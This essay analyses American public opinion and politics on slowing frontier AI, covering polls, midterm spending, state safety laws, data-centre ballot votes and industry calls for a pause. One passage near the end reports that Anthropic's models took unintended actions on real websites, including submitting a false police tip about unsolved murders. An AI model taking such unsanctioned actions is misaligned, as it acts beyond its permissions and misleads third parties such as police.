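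None of those questions made respondents choose between a slowdown and competing with China. A Fox News poll did in December 2025, and 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The choice was crude, since few people will tell a pollster that they oppose being careful. But the poll came nine months before the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, so the public's caution can't simply be a response to that call.

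Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of randomly recruited respondents, because the wording of a single poll can mislead. Each survey found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, although Pew described AI slightly differently in the earlier survey.

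The parties used to agree more about AI risk. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov recruits its respondents from volunteers, and Roser left out polls of this kind. But the change among liberals is large, and it fits the possibility that Democrats are reacting to a president who promotes AI.

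People in most other countries are more positive about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If the American government wanted an international agreement to slow AI, it would be negotiating with many governments whose voters aren't asking for one.

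### How much it mattered in the midterms

The Argument's survey, conducted in May and June 2026, also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Of the 27% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) did not name it. Roughly two thirds of those who did name AI did not think extinction likely, so they must have had some other reason, such as jobs.

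Those answers came before the public argument over AI risk in September, and AI may have moved up since. But on election day about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), so at most about 3 in 10 could have named AI.

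Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

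More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for that cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the money had at least drawn more attention to AI.

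By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest such effort, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

The industry's candidates did badly, but a backlash against AI is only one possible reason. Most Republicans funded by either the industry or the safety camp lost, and a national swing to the Democrats explains that better than AI does. The combined record of the crypto and AI committees looks even worse, with nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). But that record mostly reflects the cryptocurrency industry, which supplied $170 million of the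 committees' $250 million (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

There is stronger evidence that data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, moved votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to them helped shape key races. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican, so party mattered more to many voters. Fear of frontier AI itself did not clearly decide any race.

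### Laws about paperwork, polls about speed

California came close to enacting a strong law on frontier AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

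Polls that supporters of SB 1047 paid for found large majorities in favour of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, paid for a poll whose question mentioned heavy fines and companies leaving the state, and more respondents opposed the bill than supported it. Few of them can have known much about the bill before the interview. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He vetoed the second bill on driverless lorries the same month.

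A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, and two other states followed. The duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for Illinois, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Status | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
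| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. New York's legislature first passed a version that, like California's SB 1047, prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition before she signed the bill in December 2025. The governors of both states therefore stopped a rule that could have delayed a model's release.

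The laws that passed placed little burden on developers. Several leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, much as the large platforms already prohibited sexual deepfakes before Congress required them to remove the images. Illinois's law comes closest to what Quinnipiac's respondents wanted, since the independent audit it requires resembles an independent safety standard. But 77% of those respondents also wanted companies to slow down or stop, and no state requires that.

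Even mild state laws have had to survive attempts at preemption. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final move against it, was worried about protections for children and musicians. The vote is not clear evidence of public support for frontier AI laws, which benefited because the freeze also threatened much more popular state AI laws.

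President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening states with the loss of some federal broadband money. An order can't repeal a state law, and New York was still registering developers in November 2026. Leading the Future still wants Congress to pass a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, but that will be harder if the Democrats who won control of Congress object.

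Trump's statements on AI changed during the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

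*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which gives him some reason to adjust his tone. He has less reason to change policy, because voters who dislike his approach don't have an obvious party to reward. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

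### Data centres

Local voters have been much more effective. On 3 November 2026 they considered 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in 40 (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents could vote on the restriction itself, and no governor or company could immediately overrule them.

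The national polls are less one-sided than the ballot results. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported in Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. At about the same time, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed to new ones in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Without the neutral answers, opposition in the Annenberg survey is 70%, so the two surveys largely agree. The ballot results were probably more one-sided because campaigners put measures forward where opposition was already strong.

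Opponents' reasons for rejecting data centres had little to do with the dangers of powerful models. Of the opponents Quinnipiac polled, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Campaigners also complained of air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A factory that used as much power and water might meet the same resistance. Still, people who fear that AI threatens their jobs or humanity can also vote against a data centre, and that may be the only AI decision on their ballot.

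How much these votes slow AI depends on which sites they block, because power is in short supply. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, and says that delayed grid connections and equipment shortages are limiting growth (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support. A town's refusal sets a company back months or years if the site has a grid connection, but does very little harm to the company if the site had no prospect of power soon.

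For now, refusals probably move most construction to places that will allow it and make it more expensive. A state or national limit would be harder to avoid within the US, though companies could still build abroad. Progress also depends on more than computing power. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. But he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a severe shortage would eventually slow progress.

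### Austria's unused reactor

Nuclear power is a precedent for restricting a technology because of harm that people feared but had not suffered. By 1978 Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. Bruno Kreisky's government wanted to switch it on and, facing growing protests, called a national referendum for 5 November. Of about 3.2 million valid votes, 50.5% were against switching it on, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes.

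Parliament banned nuclear power stations that December, and the plant never operated. Austrians had voted before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the following March, the first nuclear accident that most people remember.

Some supporters of the conservative opposition probably voted no to embarrass Kreisky rather than over safety, and the margin was so narrow that they could have decided the result. Even so, the case weakens the idea that people will restrict something only after a disaster or victims, or that they won't do so once as much money has been spent as on a finished power station. It also shows a limit on what one country's voters can do, because neighbouring countries went on building reactors.

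Americans can't hold a national referendum on AI, but Californians could use a ballot initiative to put an AI law to a public vote. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, a successful measure would reach several of the leading developers at once, if it survived the courts and federal preemption.

### Pressure from inside the industry

Some of the strongest calls for a slower pace come from people who build the models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

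In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would, among other things, let the government block risky training and require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the plan is much closer to the views voters express in polls than any law in force is.

These demands are separate from public opinion. Employees have influence because companies need their skills, as Google found over Project Maven. Their letter is not evidence of what other Americans want. The chief executives also have commercial interests. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). That suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can afford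 audits more easily than a start-up. However, a mandatory wait would most restrict the leading companies, including Amodei's own.

Voters may not welcome AI company leaders' support for a slowdown, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in those leaders. But the industry's support matters to legislators, who would otherwise face united opposition from companies warning of ruin. If the companies are sincere, they need a law, because a private agreement to slow down could break competition rules. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown already amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

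### More like killer robots or more like plate cameras?

Frontier risk has no victims comparable to the girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them. Workers who have lost jobs to AI come closest. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Those workers could bring about rules on dismissals or retraining without affecting how companies train models.

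The people who could slow frontier AI are also hard for voters to influence. A town can refuse a building, but only a state government or Congress can regulate training, and the president can veto an act of Congress. Governors blocked the strongest provisions in California and New York. On the other hand, only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a single large state can regulate most of the American companies.

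A slowdown would cost frontier AI companies and their investors far more than publishing a safety framework does, and costly restrictions rarely passed in the other cases. San Diego gave up its license plate cameras, but the people who wanted to keep them had much less money at stake.

Rivalry with China makes frontier AI look most like autonomous weapons. Trump objects that slowing down would give China an advantage, and the military powers used the same reasoning in Geneva to resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. The American public cares less about competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. But most Americans opposed autonomous weapons too, and their government kept developing them.

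The parallel has weaknesses. The heads of several AI companies have asked governments to hold them back, which drone makers have not done. An AI slowdown would also be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous drones, since the largest data centres are visible from space and need huge amounts of electricity, though inspectors might struggle to establish what was running in them. China's position could also change. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay falls far short of a treaty, but it goes further than anything Russia offered in Geneva.

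People who expect a sudden change can point to the plate cameras, where public opinion went from majority support to opposition within about a year. The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI more important to voters. If they are right, AI's low ranking among voters' concerns today is a poor guide to how they would react to a serious accident.

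A shift in public opinion on frontier AI is less likely to bring quick restrictions than the shift against the cameras was. Hundreds of councils could each cancel a camera contract on their own, and many contracts were about to expire. Opposition to the cameras also crossed party lines, while concern about AI ending humanity is increasingly partisan. After an AI accident, a government might well punish one company and let the others continue, as California did with Cruise.

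Recent incidents have been too minor to test whether public disapproval of frontier AI leads to restrictions. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. One had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who objected to the two-month delay in reporting it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip went to spam, and no law followed the disclosure.

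Audits and search logs turned vague unease about plate cameras into specific complaints that residents could take to a council. Incident reports under the new state laws could do the same for frontier AI, depending largely on how much the states publish. California plans to release only anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, and voters can do little with a summary that doesn't name the company.
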